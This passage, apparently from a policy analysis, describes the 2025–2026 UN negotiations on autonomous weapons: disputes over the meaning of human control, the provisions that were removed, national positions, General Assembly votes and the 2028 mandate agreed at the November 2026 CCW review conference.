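Israel objected that the older phrase suggested that continuous human control was required while the weapon operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgment through the system's design, the limits on a mission and the decision to activate it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session, records that Britain also supported the change, arguing that human supervision is only one of the controls an attack may need and that the essential thing is for a person to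 make the judgments the law requires. Portugal worried that the new wording might no longer require control to be human. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise control.

The experts also disagreed about timing. Ireland proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between the two, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

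According to Italy, the final text allows people to exercise control directly or indirectly. Limits that a commander sets in advance can therefore count as control. The term "context-appropriate" had left this unclear. A commander who confines a weapon to one area, one hour and one type of target could satisfy the text without watching the attack.

It is less clear how strict those limits must be. The draft under discussion that week listed measures for implementing control, such as limits on targets, area and duration, but set no maximum for any of them. Canada said that the measures should depend on the context and need not all apply together. Egypt and the Red Cross insisted that all of them were necessary. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional. After the adoption, Brazil and Norway said that the text still contained a baseline of such measures,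 whereas the Red Cross complained that it mostly restated general principles instead of guiding those who build and use the weapons.

### What the experts removed

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The negotiating group removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted the loss of a duty to repeat the legal review after modifying a system. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed some of these changes at the last minute.

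In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that, even without the deleted words, the text requires people to be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A commander can hardly do that with an unpredictable weapon. But a government accused of using such a weapon could answer that the experts had considered an explicit requirement of predictability and dropped it.

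Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating on record that it read every "must" in the text as restating duties a state already has. Those duties differ between states, because Türkiye, the United States, India and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty from which Article 36 derives a duty of human control over each attack. For these four states, the argument that existing law already requires meaningful human control has to rest on customary law, whose content is easier to dispute.

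### Two tiers

Many governments favour a "two-tier" approach to autonomous weapons. It would ban systems that cannot comply with the law of war and restrict all others by requiring armed forces to use them with suitable control, testing and accountability. France and Spain said that the September text follows this approach.

The first tier bans little that is not already illegal. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians in any setting is unlawful today. The ban would have more effect if it stopped states from building such weapons. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) would have barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that they could not use lawfully, except for the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures. Without references to design and development, the emphasis shifts to how armed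 forces use the weapons they already have.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a first tier that adds to existing law. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) applies the second ban to systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is almost the wording that the 1997 mine ban treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. The paper warns that such weapons put wounded and surrendering soldiers at risk and that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire them.

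In the second tier, the Red Cross would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may take children home in the afternoon, and a weapon instructed that morning might still attack it.

This version of the ban is easier to apply before a battle, because lawyers can check whether a weapon's software looks for people without predicting every situation in which it might encounter them. But an army could replace that software after an inspection, so the ban would be as hard to verify as other limits on military AI. The September text no longer included the ban on targeting people or the limit to targets that are military by nature, and negotiators removed the ban on unpredictable weapons in the final week.

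### Where governments put human control

Governments disagree about when in the process a person must exercise control. Some want a person to choose every target, or at least every target that is a person. Others would accept limits that a commander sets before activating the weapon, if a treaty required them. The rest think existing law is enough and that each state can comply with it through its own design, training and orders.

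| | Where the required control comes | New binding rules? |
|---|---|---|
| **Holy See** | A person chooses, at least when the target is a human being | Yes |
| **Austria** | Humans "always" remain in control, within prohibitions and restrictions | Yes, a new protocol |
| **Brazil** | Control and judgment through compulsory measures | Yes, a new protocol |
| **Ukraine** | Not clear from reports of the conference | Would support or accept a protocol |
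| **China** | A person can suspend the weapon at any time | A ban on a narrowly defined class |
| **India** | Existing law and the guiding principles, which states apply nationally | Not now |
| **Israel** | Design, mission limits and the decision to activate | No |
| **United States** | Human judgment in applying existing law | No |
| **Russia** | Human control in forms that each state chooses | No |

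The Holy See, which is a party to the CCW, comes closest to requiring approval of every attack. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and called for an eventual ban on lethal autonomous weapons. His principle would rule out a drone that searches a trench and chooses which soldier to attack, even within limits set by a commander, but it would still allow a ship's gun to fire at a missile. None of the major military powers in the table accepts a rule this strict.

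Austria and Brazil want binding rules but do not demand a human decision for every shot. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a protocol should "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Brazil regretted that the September text no longer required weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable, which it considers part of what makes control effective.

China has supported a ban in principle for years, but on very few weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it described an unacceptable system as one that is lethal, operates without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would need all five features to be banned. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so the ban would restrict armies little. The paper allows highly autonomous weapons if people can suspend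 them at any time. This condition is stricter than the September text in one respect, since the original Harpy, which nobody can recall, would not meet it.

The governments that rely on existing law do so for different reasons. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. India worries that rules could impede research and stigmatise a technology, a concern it also raised about AI in nuclear command. It wants the GGE to discuss how states apply the agreed elements at home. The United States praised the September text's treatment of human judgment but wanted more work on how existing rules apply and on when states should review a modified weapon. It proposed specialist subgroups, more annual meetings and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

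Ukraine has a strong military interest in drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Ukraine was nevertheless among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol in November. These positions may be compatible, because a protocol that allowed terminal guidance against a target chosen by a pilot would restrict Ukraine much less than one that banned drones acting alone from attacking people.

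Despite their rhetoric, supporters of new legal limits and supporters of existing law both accept that a commander may set a weapon's limits and then let it operate. They mainly disagree about who judges whether the commander's limits were good enough. Under Russia's approach, each state would assess its own methods of control. A binding protocol would give other states a common rule to cite when they thought those methods had failed.

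### Votes in the General Assembly

Since 2023, supporters of a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, where one state cannot block a resolution. Austria led the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In the First Committee, 164 states voted for it, 5 voted against, including India and Russia, and 8 abstained.

The 2024 resolution received 161 votes in the committee, with 3 against and 13 abstentions. It led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). That autumn, 156 states voted for a third resolution, 5 voted against and 8 abstained. The United States, which had supported both earlier resolutions, voted against this one, as did Russia.

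In October 2026 the committee approved a resolution with the support of 163 states. Anews quotes a Red Cross statement that describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The number of states in favour has hardly changed in four years, but in 2023 most had only agreed to study the subject, whereas in 2026 they supported negotiations. However, voting for such a resolution does not oblige a state to join any treaty that follows, and many of the states in favour neither make nor use these weapons.

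### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, which drew on Reuters.

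The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits by prolonging the talks. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties therefore settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. English-language accounts also use "elaborate", the word Thöni and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used when speaking to reporters.

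The parties reached agreement early on Saturday 21 November. The mandate gives the GGE two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The Associated Press, as cited by LB.ua, likewise reported that the parties would continue until 2028 without committing to binding rules.

Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it fell short of the binding treaty that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted concluded by the end of 2026. She said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delaying a binding treaty put civilians at risk. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Procedural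 disputes also kept the conference from its usual work of reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules.

The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, which required the experts only to produce elements of an instrument and let them leave gaps wherever states disagreed. They must now write the instrument and say what kind it should be. But because the mandate says "develop" rather than "negotiate", a reluctant government can easily resist by taking part in drafting for two years and then maintaining that it never agreed to negotiate a treaty.

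### Consensus or a treaty outside the CCW

Any state could block a protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Supporters of a treaty could try to get round this by using Article 8 of the convention, which Panama mentioned at the preparatory meeting. It allows a majority of the parties to call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough to call one, but the CCW's practice of consensus would probably still prevent the conference from adopting a protocol over Russian or American objections.

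The alternative is to negotiate elsewhere, either in the General Assembly or at a conference of willing states. Canada and other governments did this after CCW members agreed on only modest rules for mines in 1996, and the result was the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2008 a similar group banned cluster munitions. These states could write strong rules because they did not need the consent of governments that wanted to keep the weapons.

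The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty. Singapore argued in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against moving the talks because competing forums could deepen the divisions.

A treaty can influence states that refuse to join it. After the Mine Ban Treaty was signed in 1997, many mine producers lost customers, and even some governments outside the treaty stopped exporting mines. But a treaty's influence weakens when countries feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all began to leave the mine treaty because of the danger from Russia. They might be just as reluctant to give up autonomous drones while Russia was using them.

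Mines are also easier to ban than autonomous weapons, because a government can count its stock and destroy it in front of observers. It cannot show in the same way that its drones will never select their own targets, since a software update could give them that ability. Members of an outside treaty would have to trust each other on this, and the treaty would not bind the armies most likely to use such weapons against them.

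Negotiation by consensus has had one clear success. In 1995 the CCW parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But blinding lasers had limited military value, whereas autonomous weapons are already useful in Ukraine, and the Pentagon is setting up a command for them.

The CCW is the better forum for restraining the states that now field the most advanced weapons, because a treaty negotiated outside it would not bind them. Rules agreed in the CCW are likely to resemble the September text, which calls for human judgment but leaves each army wide discretion over how to exercise it. An outside treaty would suit governments that want a firm ban on targeting people and are willing to accept one before other states do.

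Supporters of binding rules do not have to choose immediately between the CCW and a treaty outside it. The GGE's drafting could supply most of the text for either, and the possibility of an outside treaty gives opponents some reason to compromise, but only if they believe supporters would pursue one. Supporters would therefore have to agree before 2028 on what they would do if the CCW failed again. Even some governments sympathetic to binding rules, such as Singapore and South Africa, are not yet ready to leave the CCW.
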